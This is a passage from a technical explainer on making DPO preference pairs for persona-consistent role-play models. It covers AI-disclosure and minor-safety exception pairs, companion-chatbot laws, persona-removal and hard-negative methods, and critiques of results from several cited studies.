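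When someone asks if Mara is an AI, the right reply also depends on whether the question comes from a character or the user. If the wife shouts "Are you even human?" after a cold remark, "Last I looked" is a good reply. If the user sincerely wants to know, Mara's honesty doesn't help, because a woman in 1950 would truthfully say she is human. The chosen reply should then be something like "Yes, I'm an AI playing Mara. We can carry on whenever you like."

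A conversation may not reveal that the user in a romantic scene is a minor, so the context has to include the user's age. A trainer can write the same mild flirtation twice, with a system prompt that lists the user as an adult in one version and as 15 in the other, and swap the chosen and rejected replies between the two. For the 15-year-old, the chosen reply ends the romance without scolding and offers to continue the story without it.

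### What users gain and what they risk

Exceptions have a downside because people value these characters. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adult users of role-play companions. They then followed 102 adults, who talked to characters played by GPT-4.1 for seven days and stopped for the next seven. Interviewees said that the characters listened without judging, kept them company and helped them manage anxiety. In the two-week study, mood tended to rise during each day's sessions. But one interviewee complained that characters became sexual when that wasn't wanted, and another found that a harsh persona made them angrier and stayed on their mind afterwards.

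The evidence on longer-term effects is weaker. Depression scores fell over the week of use in the two groups that began with the highest scores, but there was no control group, and people who start with high scores often improve anyway. Deng and colleagues report that scores in one of these groups, which had ten people, rose significantly after use stopped. They give a p-value of 0.040 for a test statistic of Z = 1.05, but that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so the rebound is doubtful.

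The conversation logs are more useful to someone writing preference pairs. A moderation tool, whose results two researchers checked, flagged 24% of exchanges in the psychologically healthiest group and 9% in the group with high depression, loneliness and anxiety. Most of the flags were for violence or harassment. In one supposed case of harassment, the superhero Miles Morales agrees with the user that the people at the top are "fat cats". If the model had broken character at every flag, it would have interrupted about a quarter of the exchanges in the group that seemed to need interruption least.

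The characters mostly played along with violence but turned down explicit sexual requests in their own voices, often with a joke. Users' moods sometimes dropped after these refusals, even though the characters stayed in role. In another exchange, a participant from the most distressed group asked Walter White, the drug-making chemistry teacher of *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The character chose death. Deng and colleagues call this particularly concerning because the system couldn't reliably tell role-play from a real decision. On its face, the question is about a television character's motives, and a crisis message would have broken character needlessly. The same answer would be dangerous if the user had talked earlier about their own despair. Exception pairs therefore need to include the preceding conversation as well as the last message, and some should come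 from late in a conversation, because refusals can change as it gets longer.

### Developers' rules and companion-chatbot law

AI companies' policies settle some of these choices for the trainer. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, covers risky situations, honesty and personality in both ChatGPT and products that other companies build on its models. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to fit the spec more closely. OpenAI's safeguards for users under 18 require the model to take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexualised role-play, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It must also point people to emergency services or basic safety information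 when a life is at risk, whatever the company deploying it has instructed.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates the companies that operate companion chatbots. Under LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. It must also maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law doesn't require the character to deliver these messages. The operator can show an adult an on-screen notice that Mara is artificial while she stays in character in 1950. Training still matters, because Mara would undermine the notice if she insisted to a sincere questioner that she is human.

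SB 243 also requires operators to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material. SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", will replace these duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new obligations start on 1 July, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does not delay the removal of the old duties, so on a literal reading they end six months before most of the new ones start.

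From July, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to be human. They must also repeat the notice that it is an AI during long sessions, though Deng and colleagues cite recent arguments that such repeated reminders may carry risks. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children, in which case adults lose romantic characters too. If operators determine ages, Eichen and Leong explain, app developers will receive an age bracket for each user, which could supply the age line in the training contexts described above.

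Other states are passing similar laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted three in force by September 2026 and nine due to start in 2027. In October New York enacted another, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm in conversations with minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

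These rules are hard to apply to a character like Mara. Adam's Law also covers claims to a child that the chatbot is "capable of emotion", and it doesn't specify whether a fictional woman's grief for her brother counts as such a claim. Another provision affects her consistency by requiring operators to switch off, by default, the use of a child's earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change this setting, so a 14-year-old who comes back to Mara the next day will usually have to tell her about the trawler again.

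## Making pairs by removing or changing the persona

A trainer can write a few hundred exception pairs by hand, but there are often thousands of ordinary pairs. The easiest way to produce them is to have a model write the rejected reply without the right profile. Suppose a user asks Mara whether she misses her old job. With her profile in the prompt, a model might answer, "Fog, sometimes. Not the forms." Without it, the same model might answer, "I loved my career, but retirement has given me time for new hobbies!" The trainer marks the first answer as chosen without reading either, assuming that a reply written with the profile is more in character.

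The DPO loss then uses the same context, x = (P, C), for both replies, where P is the full profile and C is the conversation so far, even though the model wrote the rejected reply from C alone. Training therefore makes the answer about hobbies less likely when Mara's profile is in the prompt, which pushes the model away from what it would write if it ignored the profile. When the profile makes no difference, as in a reply to "Good morning", the two replies are much the same and the model learns little from the pair.

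### An empty profile

Ji and colleagues combine this idea with self-questioning in a method called Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning (PCL). Before each reply, the model writes and answers five questions about the character and the conversation. In one example, the character is Chen Jinmo, a fishmonger and assassin. Gao Qiqiang, who once used Chen as a killer, tells him that a man called Li Hongwei is awake. The questions cover who each man is, why Gao is telling Chen this, what Chen feels towards Gao and how he would respond. The model's answers describe Chen as cautious and having mixed feelings, so in the reply Chen asks about Li's condition.

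Training has four steps:

1. Small models often get the question-and-answer format wrong, so a GPT model writes 1,000 examples and the small model imitates them.
2. The small model answers each training context twice. The output it writes with the profile becomes the chosen one, and the output it writes with an empty profile becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
4. After each epoch, the updated model writes a fresh set of pairs.

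The GPT model in the first step is optional. When Qwen-7B-Chat wrote its own warm-up examples, it scored 58.4 out of 100, compared with 58.8 with GPT's help and 57.0 before training.

The pairs contain the five questions and answers as well as the final line. With an empty profile, the model can only guess what Chen feels towards Gao, so much of the difference between the chosen and rejected outputs is probably in the questions and answers, which the user doesn't need to see.

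Ji and colleagues tested PCL on CharacterEval, with all 77 characters in both the training and the test data. They also tried each half of the method separately. The table gives the average over the benchmark's three groups of metrics, out of 5:

| Version | Qwen-7B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 2.849 | 2.934 |
| Self-questioning alone | 2.863 | 2.975 |
| Preference training alone | 2.890 | 2.974 |
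| Both | 2.941 | 3.027 |

For Qwen-7B, the combined gain of 0.092 is larger than the sum of the two separate gains (0.055). The reported total is slightly too high because it uses an average of 2.750 for the attractiveness metrics, while the four underlying scores average 2.717. Correcting this lowers the total to 2.930 and the gain to 0.081. Self-questioning did more for GPT-4, a stronger model that Ji and colleagues only prompted, raising its score from 3.01 to 3.14.

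The average also hides large movements in opposite directions. These are some of the scores for Qwen-7B:

| Metric | Before | After PCL |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge exposure | 1.956 | 2.431 |
| Knowledge accuracy | 2.728 | 3.051 |
| Communication skills | 2.791 | 3.186 |
| Consistency across the conversation | 3.229 | 3.224 |
| Persona-utterance (voice) | 2.780 | 2.641 |
| Variety of expression | 2.052 | 1.857 |
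| Human-likeness | 3.036 | 2.756 |
| Persona-behaviour (actions in brackets) | 2.605 | 2.144 |

After PCL, the model mentioned more of what the profile contains and got more of it right, but it sounded less like the character and less like a person. The score for not contradicting itself over a conversation stayed flat, so the experiment gives no sign that PCL helps Qwen-7B stay in character for longer. Ji and colleagues suggest that persona-behaviour fell because writing good stage directions requires information about the surroundings that the model doesn't have, but that wouldn't explain the loss of the character's voice. Ordinary SFT on the same data lowered the same four metrics by similar amounts, so fine-tuning in general may be the cause.

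All these numbers come from CharacterRM, the benchmark's own imperfect scoring model. Human raters favored PCL more strongly, at least for Qwen-7B. Ten researchers and interns at the company made 500 comparisons and preferred the PCL version in 303 and the original in 60, with 137 ties. For Baichuan2-7B the result was much closer, 262 to 195. The raters made one overall choice that also covered conversational ability and appeal, so their votes don't measure persona consistency alone.

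In a harder test, Ji and colleagues trained on 60 characters and tested on the other 17. Qwen-7B's score rose from 2.849 to 2.908, which they take as evidence that the skill transfers to new characters. However, the baseline scores they give for these 17 characters match those for all 77 to three decimal places, in every group of metrics and for both models. Testing on different characters would almost certainly have changed these scores, so the baselines most likely come from the earlier test. If so, part of the gain could reflect which 17 characters were drawn.

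### A profile from another conversation

An empty profile tends to produce a bland reply, whereas a wrong one can produce a reply that contradicts the persona. In *Persona-Consistent Dialogue Generation via Pseudo Preference Tuning*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2025) use wrong profiles to generate the rejected replies. They first fine-tune a model to imitate the human replies in PersonaChat, the crowdworkers' conversations that Shea and Yu also used. For each conversation, they then pick a random profile from another conversation and have the model reply as that person. In their example, a user asks about pets, and the real profile includes a cat. The chosen reply is the human's, "Yes. I have a very cute cat." The rejected reply is "No. I have no pets," which the model writes when given the profile of a physician who has no pets.

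To find out whether the swap matters, Takayama and colleagues ran a control in which the model wrote the rejected replies with the correct profile. They tested the models much as Shea and Yu did, by checking which of about 30 candidate replies each one found most likely. The table shows how often Llama 2 13B picked each kind of reply:

| Training | Best reply | Other reply that fits | Unrelated | Contradiction |
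|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 31.7% | 33.6% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| DPO, correct profile for rejected replies | 31.5% | 40.0% | 14.4% | 14.0% |
| DPO, swapped profile for rejected replies | 41.7% | 38.6% | 7.9% | 11.8% |

Most of the fall in contradictions happened without any swapping. In the control, where the chosen and rejected replies differ mainly in whether a person or a model wrote them, contradictions fell by about 10 percentage points. Swapping removed only another two, so reporting the contradictions without the control would have given it too much credit. The main benefit of swapping was in picking the best reply, which the model did more often only after training on swapped profiles.

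The method also needs a competent model to write the rejected replies. GPT-2 Medium got worse when it trained on its own pairs, with contradictions rising from 39.9% to 47.4%, but they fell to 30.6% when it trained on pairs that Llama 2 13B had written. (The published figures for GPT-2 Medium with and without swapping are identical in all four categories, which looks like a copying error, so only the Llama control is informative.)

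GPT-4o preferred the trained models to their SFT versions in most comparisons. Human raters broadly agreed, favouring the DPO model in 60% of 109 pairs of Japanese replies and the SFT model in 27%. But the published examples show the fault that users complained about in Shea and Yu's most consistent chatbot. When a user asks about the weather, the trained Llama 2 7B says it's humid and adds that it is glad not to play video games outside. When another user asks if it has dogs, it says no, then mentions its two brothers and says it lives in Wisconsin, though the only detail about Wisconsin in its profile is that it grew up there.

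### The conversation without a profile

In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use human replies as the chosen ones, but their model writes the rejected replies from the dialogue history alone. Before this preference training, they fine-tune the model to pick the profile sentence most relevant to the conversation and to write a reply. The finished model first picks a profile sentence, then writes its reply from a new prompt that highlights that sentence.

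Li and colleagues measure consistency by using a classifier to compare a reply with each sentence in the profile. The reply gets +1 for each sentence it follows from, −1 for each it contradicts and 0 for the rest. On PersonaChat, preference training raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.641 to 0.909. Good examples alone were not enough to produce this gain. In a control, the model was trained directly on the human replies, without any rejected ones, and scored 0.442. GPT-2 scored 0.811 with pairs and 0.476 without.

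The size of the gain is harder to trust because Li and colleagues used the same consistency score, measured on validation data, to decide when to stop training. Human raters saw a much smaller difference, giving the full method 2.82 out of 3 for persona consistency and the best alternative on the same model 2.69.

The score also rewards reciting the profile. In one test conversation, a vet mentions having a dog and later says there are lots of doctors in Florida. The models' assigned persona works in healthcare and has a dog called Pedro. All three models that Li and colleagues trained give Pedro's name in their replies, and Llama's reply then includes the question "Do you have any pet?", which the vet had already answered. Both raters still gave Llama's reply full marks for fluency, coherence and persona consistency.

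Some of this reciting may come from matching words. PersonaChat includes a second set of profiles, reworded so that they share no words with the originals. When Li and colleagues trained on the reworded profiles and kept the test set the same, Llama's score fell from 0.909 to 0.625, and other methods' scores fell too. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), which introduced PersonaChat, reported a similar problem. One model ranked the correct next line first 31.8% of the time without a profile, 50.9% with the original profile, and 35.4% with a reworded one, so rewording removed most of the benefit of having a profile.

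### Scoring a reply against each statement

A trainer can also leave the profile in place, let the model write two replies to the same prompt, and then work out which is more faithful to the profile. Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, do this with the Active-Passive-Constraint score. They break a profile into single statements. If the user's message concerns a statement, the statement is *active*, and the reply should follow from it. Otherwise it is *passive*, and the reply only has to avoid contradicting it.

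For one statement, Peng and Shang calculate

score = g × e + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

where g is the probability that the statement is relevant to the message, e the probability that the reply follows from the statement (entailment), and c the probability that the two contradict each other. Take the statement "Mara is a retired harbour pilot". A user asks what she did for a living, and she says, "Brought ships in." If g = 0.9, e = 0.8 and c = 0.05, the score is

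0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.72 + 0.095 = 0.815

The sum of the scores for all the statements is the expected number of statements that the reply satisfies. Most statements are irrelevant to any given message, so even a reply with no content gets a high total. Peng and Shang therefore also report a version that subtracts the score a completely neutral reply would get. For this statement, the neutral score is 0.1, which leaves 0.715.

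Peng and Shang estimate the probabilities with two small classifiers trained to imitate GPT-4's labels, which the classifiers match about 90% of the time. To make preference pairs, they sample two replies from the model and keep the pair if the scores differ by more than 0.2. They start with only 100 pairs for each character.

Preference training on these pairs improved role-play of three invented characters, whose profiles had 8, 19 and 30 statements. The best version of Gemma 7B looked up the five most relevant statements before each reply, and its human ratings rose from 6.8 to 7.6, 6.8 to 8.2 and 5.8 to 7.0 out of 10. However, each character answered only ten questions, all in single-turn conversations. For six well-known figures with up to 599 statements, the average score, after subtracting the neutral reply's score, rose from 5.7 to 6.9, but it fell slightly for Spartacus and Cleopatra.

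The formula has a weakness that matters for consistency. Here are three possible answers to the question about Mara's job, with illustrative probabilities and g = 0.9 throughout:

| Reply | e | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brought ships in." | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.815 |
| "That's my business." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.140 |
| "I ran a bakery." | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.023 |

The false answer scores barely lower than the evasive one because a relevant statement affects the score only through entailment, and it entails neither reply. If these two replies formed a pair and scored the same on the rest of the profile, the difference of 0.117 would fall below the threshold. The trainer would then discard the pair, even though the false answer flatly contradicts the statement and the evasive one might be just what Mara would say.

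Peng and Shang acknowledge that the score weights every statement equally and counts near-duplicates twice. It also captures little about voice, since "Brought ships in" fits "She speaks in short, dry sentences" but doesn't follow logically from it.

Sampling two replies from the same prompt also stops working once the model rarely makes mistakes. The model in *Eeyore* (2025), which simulates patients with depression, already followed 96% of a profile's attributes on average. To get clear differences between replies, *Eeyore* instead generated the rejected reply from an altered profile. GPT-4o then checked that the chosen reply followed its profile more closely than the rejected reply followed the altered one.

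### What else separates the two replies

Removing the persona changes more than the persona. The four methods leave different clues to which reply is the chosen one:

| Method | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Possible clues besides the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Model with profile | Same model, empty profile | Length, detail, quality of the self-answers |
| Takayama and colleagues | Human | Model with another profile | Human or machine style |
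| Li and colleagues | Human | Model with no profile | Human or machine style, amount of detail |
| Peng and Shang | Model with profile | Same model, same profile | Whatever the classifiers favour |

Adding a persona can make replies worse in some ways. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a judge model compared replies that six models wrote with and without a persona. It more often preferred the persona replies for depth of expertise and for following procedures, but it favoured the replies without a persona for avoiding fabrication, and did so for all six models. The experiment used practical tasks rather than fictional characters, but it suggests that a trainer who always picks the reply written with a persona may also be rewarding fabrication.

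Since DPO responds to any difference between the two replies, the model can learn these clues instead of the persona. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) calls them spurious features because they tend to accompany the preferred reply but aren't the reason it is preferred.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong such a clue can be when one fixed source writes all the chosen replies and another writes all the rejected ones. Let p⁺ be the share of chosen replies with some feature and p⁻ the share of rejected ones. If the two sources write independently, someone who looks only at this feature can identify the chosen reply with accuracy

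A = ½ + ½ |p⁺ − p⁻|

Suppose 10% of the human replies end with a question to the user, compared with 60% of the model's. Then A = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so this habit alone is enough to identify the chosen reply three times out of four. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this, because the gap between the sources stays the same.

Curci and colleagues studied pairs in which a larger model always writes the chosen reply and a smaller one the rejected reply. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen reply was longer 82% of the time. With two OLMo 2 models, length was almost no help in telling the replies apart, but a classifier given only formatting features, such as bold type, could still distinguish chosen from rejected answers to maths problems fairly well (AUROC 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). For another pair of models, the separation was perfect.

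Models learned to rank such pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than pairs from a mixed dataset that a judge model had labelled. But when Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo model, its average on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points with the fixed pairs and rose by 4.8 with the mixed dataset. They didn't remove the stylistic clues directly, so they haven't proved that the clues caused the worse results. None of their tests involved role-play, but pairs made by having a model write with and without a profile also come from two fixed sources.

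### Checking for a shortcut

Based on the formula, the trainer can run a quick test for shortcuts before training. The trainer fits a simple classifier that sees each reply's length, punctuation, formatting and opening words, but not the profile or the conversation. Both replies to a prompt must go into the same part of the data, so that the classifier isn't trained on one and tested on the other. If it picks the chosen reply much more than half the time, the pairs contain a shortcut. The trainer should also test different kinds of conversation separately, because opposite patterns can cancel out in the overall result. For example, chosen replies might be shorter in small talk and longer in arguments.

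A classifier finds only the features that someone thought to list. A broader test is to train a second model on the same pairs with the profiles deleted. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an equivalent test in *mDPO* with a model that answers questions about images. They trained it on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On a benchmark for made-up visual details, the version trained without images did about as well, so DPO had taught the model to prefer certain kinds of answer without using the images. If a role-playing model improves just as much when trained without profiles, the pairs haven't taught it to use them.

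Wang and colleagues' remedy also carries over naturally to profiles, although they didn't try it there. They add a comparison in which the answer stays the same and only the image changes. For a persona, with P as the right profile and P′ as a wrong one, the extra loss would be

L = −log σ(β(Δ(y⁺ | P, C) − Δ(y⁺ | P′, C)))

where Δ is again the change in log-probability since preference training began. Because y⁺ is on both sides, its length and style can't give the answer away. "Fog, sometimes. Not the forms" should become more likely under Mara's profile than under Tull's. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with invented details fell from 56% with ordinary DPO to 42%, although they had made another change to the loss at the same time.

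A trainer can get a similar effect with ordinary DPO by using every reply twice, once as the chosen reply and once as the rejected one. Suppose the user asks what to do with a free afternoon. Mara says, "Watch the boats," and Tull says, "Sleep, if Harold stays away." Under Mara's profile her answer is chosen and his is rejected, and under Tull's profile the labels switch. Any feature of the replies alone is therefore equally common among the chosen and rejected replies, so p⁺ equals p⁻ and the accuracy is exactly one half.

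The model can still succeed with this arrangement by matching words, since Tull's answer and profile both name Harold. Testing on reworded profiles would expose that. Another useful test is a message unrelated to the profile, such as a question about the weather. If the model brings up Harold anyway, it has learned to recite the profile. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) trains against a related fault in question answering, using pairs whose rejected replies include some where an irrelevant persona distracted the model.

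Filtering by length is simpler but cruder. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese language model whose developers discarded any pair in which one reply had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. With Mara, that rule would discard a six-token reply paired with a ten-token one, and many of the pairs that train the model to keep her brief.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a paper on updating a model's factual knowledge, instead adds pairs of equally accurate replies, labelled so that the average difference in style cancels out at the start of training. The model can still learn style differences if they correlate with accuracy across pairs. A role-play trainer would also have to decide which differences to cancel, because a persona's style is part of what the model should learn. Short sentences are a shortcut if every chosen reply in the dataset has them, but not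 if they appear only when the profile calls for them.

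## Making rejected replies that are almost right

A trainer can remove most shortcuts by making each rejected reply a near copy of the chosen one with a single fault. Researchers call such a reply a hard negative. The model can't distinguish it from the chosen reply by length, format or general manner, so it has to learn to recognise the fault.

Suppose the trainer wants to teach Mara's honesty. The chosen reply is a blunt truth, and the rejected one is a cheerful list of coping strategies that also contains a lie. DPO can widen the gap between them through any difference, including length. If the list has 60 tokens and training lowers each token's log-probability by 0.5, the total falls by 30. With β = 0.1, that alone gives a scaled margin of 3, which reduces the pair's gradient weight to about a tenth of its initial value. The model can reach this margin by making lists less likely, without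 learning anything about lying.

With a near copy, much of the reply cancels out. A reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gap is too:

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = Σₜ δₜ⁺ − Σₜ δₜ⁻

Here δₜ is the change in the log-probability of token t, given the context and the tokens before it. If both replies begin "No. I waited nine days. The", those tokens have the same δ in both sums and cancel. The gap can come only from the first word that differs and the words after it. Later words that the replies share contribute only to the extent that the changed word alters their δ.

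D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested near copies on general instructions. Llama 3 8B answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer while keeping most of it. The revision became the chosen reply and the original the rejected one. Their token overlap averaged 43%, compared with 24% in a control where GPT-4-turbo wrote its answers from scratch. Training on the revisions produced a better model than training on any of the other three datasets they compared. Pan and colleagues suspect that strong contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen replies. That may not explain the advantage over the control, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen replies in both datasets. However, the revisions improved clarity, correctness and engagement all at once, so the experiment supports using pairs with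 small differences but doesn't show that they should differ in only one quality.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) isolates a single difference, but in models that turn texts into vectors for comparison, not in chatbots. Each training example had a statement, one that agreed with it and one that disagreed. When the disagreeing statement kept the original wording but reversed the stance, accuracy on difficult cases was 78.9%. When the agreeing statement instead expressed the same stance in new words, accuracy was 74.1%. Combining the two gave 79.9%, which suggests that a trainer should also vary the wording of good replies.

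### Five faults in answer to one question

The trawlerman's wife is still waiting for news. Earlier in the conversation, Mara told her that she once waited nine days to hear about her brother. A note on the scene, which the model sees along with the profile, adds that the waiting never got easier. The wife asks, "Does it get easier, the waiting?" The chosen reply is:

> No. I waited nine days. The wireless gave us nothing. I still listen.

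It has 13 words, and so does each of the rejected replies:

| Fault | Rejected reply | What the pair teaches | What the checker consults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | "Unfortunately not. Despite nine days' waiting, the wireless provided nothing. I still listen." | Putting the same facts in short, dry sentences | The profile's line on how she speaks |
| Knowledge | "No. I waited nine days. The satellites gave us nothing. I still listen." | Staying within what she could know in 1950 | The date of the first satellite, 1957 |
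| Values | "Yes. I waited nine days. The wireless gave us nothing. I still listen." | Telling the truth when a lie would be kinder | The profile's line on lying, and the scene note |
| Emotion | "No. I waited nine days. The wireless gave us nothing. I soon forgot." | Letting her grief last | Any event that could explain indifference |
| Earlier statement | "No. I waited two days. The wireless gave us nothing. I still listen." | Keeping to what she has already said | Her earlier message |

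The voice pair changes the most words because voice affects the whole reply, so the checker has to confirm that both versions state the same facts. The values pair works only because of the scene note. Without it, waiting might have got easier for Mara, in which case "Yes" would be an honest answer.

The checker can also change the line of context that makes a rejected reply wrong and see if the reply is still worse than the chosen one. If the scene moves to 1995, the satellites are no longer an anachronism. Without Mara's message about the nine days, "two days" is as good as "nine". A reply that still looks worse after the change probably has a second fault.

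Requiring the checker to quote the words that decide its verdict helps. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) had two judge models assess whether a counsellor's reply kept a client's goal in view. The judges' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.33 to 0.60 once the instructions required them to quote the words that kept the goal in view.

A language model can write the faulty versions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes a prompt for this kind of edit, which lists the attributes to change and forbids changing any others. But one pair per fault isn't enough. A model trained on the knowledge pair alone could learn never to say "satellites", so the trainer also needs examples of other anachronisms and of modern characters who mention satellites correctly. The values pairs likewise need some questions to which the painful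 truth is "yes", or the model may learn to always say no.

Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) made values pairs on a much larger scale in *RoleCDE*, writing nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ordinary ethical norms. For example, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. Without training, GPT-5.1 sided with the role in 25% of the dilemmas and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Preference training slightly raised the similarity score between Qwen2.5 7B's stated reasons and the role's values, from 0.258 to 0.274, but SFT raised it to 0.360. Such pairs also teach a model to put its role above ethics, so they need limits like those on the poisoner in the murder mystery.

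### When the rejected reply is acceptable

The closer a rejected reply is to the chosen one, the more likely it is that the character could have said it. "I soon forgot" is the riskiest of the five. A proud woman might say it to stop a stranger from pitying her, and a reader would understand that she didn't mean it. Mara has already told the wife about her nine days, so bravado is unlikely here. Earlier in the conversation, "I soon forgot" would be a good line, and the pair would teach the model to avoid it.

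*AIR* (2025), a study of general-purpose preference data, found that pairs of replies whose scores differed by two or three points gave better results than pairs that differed by one point, where the labels were noisy, or by four or more, where the comparison was too easy. A filter based on this result could discard many hard negatives, because one wrong word may hardly affect a reply's overall score. For these pairs, the trainer should look for a clear difference in score on the criterion at issue and no difference on the others.

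Pairs can also teach the wrong lesson when each reply is better in some respect, like the first two answers to the trawlerman's wife. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a prompt with six requirements, A to F. One reply meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. If the first is the chosen reply, the model may learn that E and F are undesirable. The paper's remedy is to change E and F in the prompt to their opposites, so that the first reply meets all six requirements and the second meets only D. A role-play trainer could do the same by editing the profile. For example, "He will. Put the kettle on" would be the right answer if the profile described a harbour pilot who speaks as drily as Mara but lies to spare people's feelings.

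Even a well-made hard negative may teach a model nothing if the model would never have written it. Chen and colleagues trained three small models to counsel people who resist changing a habit such as heavy drinking. A counsellor can fail by giving in to the client or by arguing. Before training, the models argued in 24% to 60% of sampled replies but gave in less than 9% of the time, and training them not to give in had no measurable effect. After training only on bad replies that another model had scripted, the model ranked about 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its own replies stayed the same. Its replies changed only when the rejected replies were its own failures.

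Training the models not to argue also made them worse at keeping the client's goal in view. A judge model compared the trained models' replies with the originals and preferred the trained version on this measure only 38% to 40% of the time. For respecting the client's autonomy, the trained versions won 61%, 55% and 51% of comparisons. A counsellor who argues is still talking about the drinking, so training against arguing also discouraged persistence. Mixing in replies in which the counsellor gave in barely reduced this effect. By the same logic, pairs that penalise only Mara's kind lies could make her less kind as well as more honest. The trainer can reduce this risk by making the honest reply in each pair as kind as the lie.

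One way to get realistic rejected replies is to repair the model's own mistakes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *StageWell* for emotional-support conversations in Chinese. They used 1,849 faulty replies as the rejected ones and made the chosen ones by fixing a specific fault in each, such as suggesting action too early. The rejected replies averaged 46 characters and the chosen ones 44. The average quality score over four models rose from 2.67 to 3.82 after SFT and to 3.99 after preference training on these pairs, so most of the gain came from SFT. These scores don't show whether repairing single faults works better than ordinary preference training.

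### The right character at the wrong time

Hard negatives can also come from a character's own past. If the model is playing Mara in 1950, a reply she would have given in 1930, when her brother was alive, would have much the same voice and values but be wrong about him. In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark and a training set around such changes, using 87 characters from 19 novels.

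Language models traced how a character's value, motive or relationship develops over the story, and divided each of these *arcs* into phases. In one arc, Harry Potter goes from wanting wrongdoers punished in the first book to forgiving them in the fifth. A *probe* puts the character in the same situation in every phase. When a former bully asks for help, the early Harry refuses, a later one hesitates and the last one agrees. The benchmark has 570 arcs and 4,854 probes. Some probes use a scene from the book, some use a new scene in the same world, and others move the character to a different era.

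Song and colleagues trained on 12 of the novels. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on replies generated by GPT-5.4-mini, which was given the reference answers, and then ran DPO on 14,671 pairs. In each pair, the chosen reply is the reference answer for the character's current phase, and the rejected reply is the one for a neighbouring phase, which suits the character but not the current phase.

They tested the model on five other novels, for which human readers had approved 205 of 223 proposed arcs. A judge model compared each reply with the reference answer and scored its action, its reasoning, and whether the action followed from the reference reasoning. A fourth score covers a probe's replies in all phases together and measures whether they change in the right direction over the story. These are the averages out of 100 when the prompt includes the character's arc so far:

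| Version of Qwen3-32B | Scenes from the book | New scenes, same world | Scenes in another era | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.0 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 50.1 |
| After SFT | 59.1 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| After SFT and DPO | 55.4 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 60.4 |

SFT accounts for most of the overall gain. Adding DPO gave better results than SFT alone on 940 of 1,750 probes and worse results on 702. In one improved case, the SFT model has Don Quixote announce "I go in service of order" in every phase, while the DPO model drops the knightly manner once he has repented and has him speak of coming home. Taking the rejected reply from a neighbouring phase probably helps because both replies sound like Don Quixote and differ only in how he has changed.

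However, DPO lost 3.7 points on scenes from the book. Song and colleagues attribute this to rejected replies that were acceptable. A scene from the book leaves the character little choice, so answers from neighbouring phases often overlap. An automatic check couldn't clearly separate at least one pair of neighbouring answers in 68.5% of the test probes based on book scenes, compared with 35.4% for new scenes in the same world and 22.8% for other eras. The losses and gains fit this pattern, although retraining without the overlapping pairs would be a more direct test.

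The judge may also have favored the trained model's style, which uses the first person and present tense, whereas untrained Qwen tends to narrate from outside. As a control, Song and colleagues prompted untrained Qwen to answer in the first person on 150 probes. Qwen's score fell from 53.8 to 50.0, while the DPO model scored 56.7, so switching to the first person doesn't by itself produce the gain. But the instruction also led Qwen to invent speeches for characters who should stay silent, and to mention Voldemort in a scene set in a city transit hub. These errors lowered its score for reasons unrelated to the first person, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of style.

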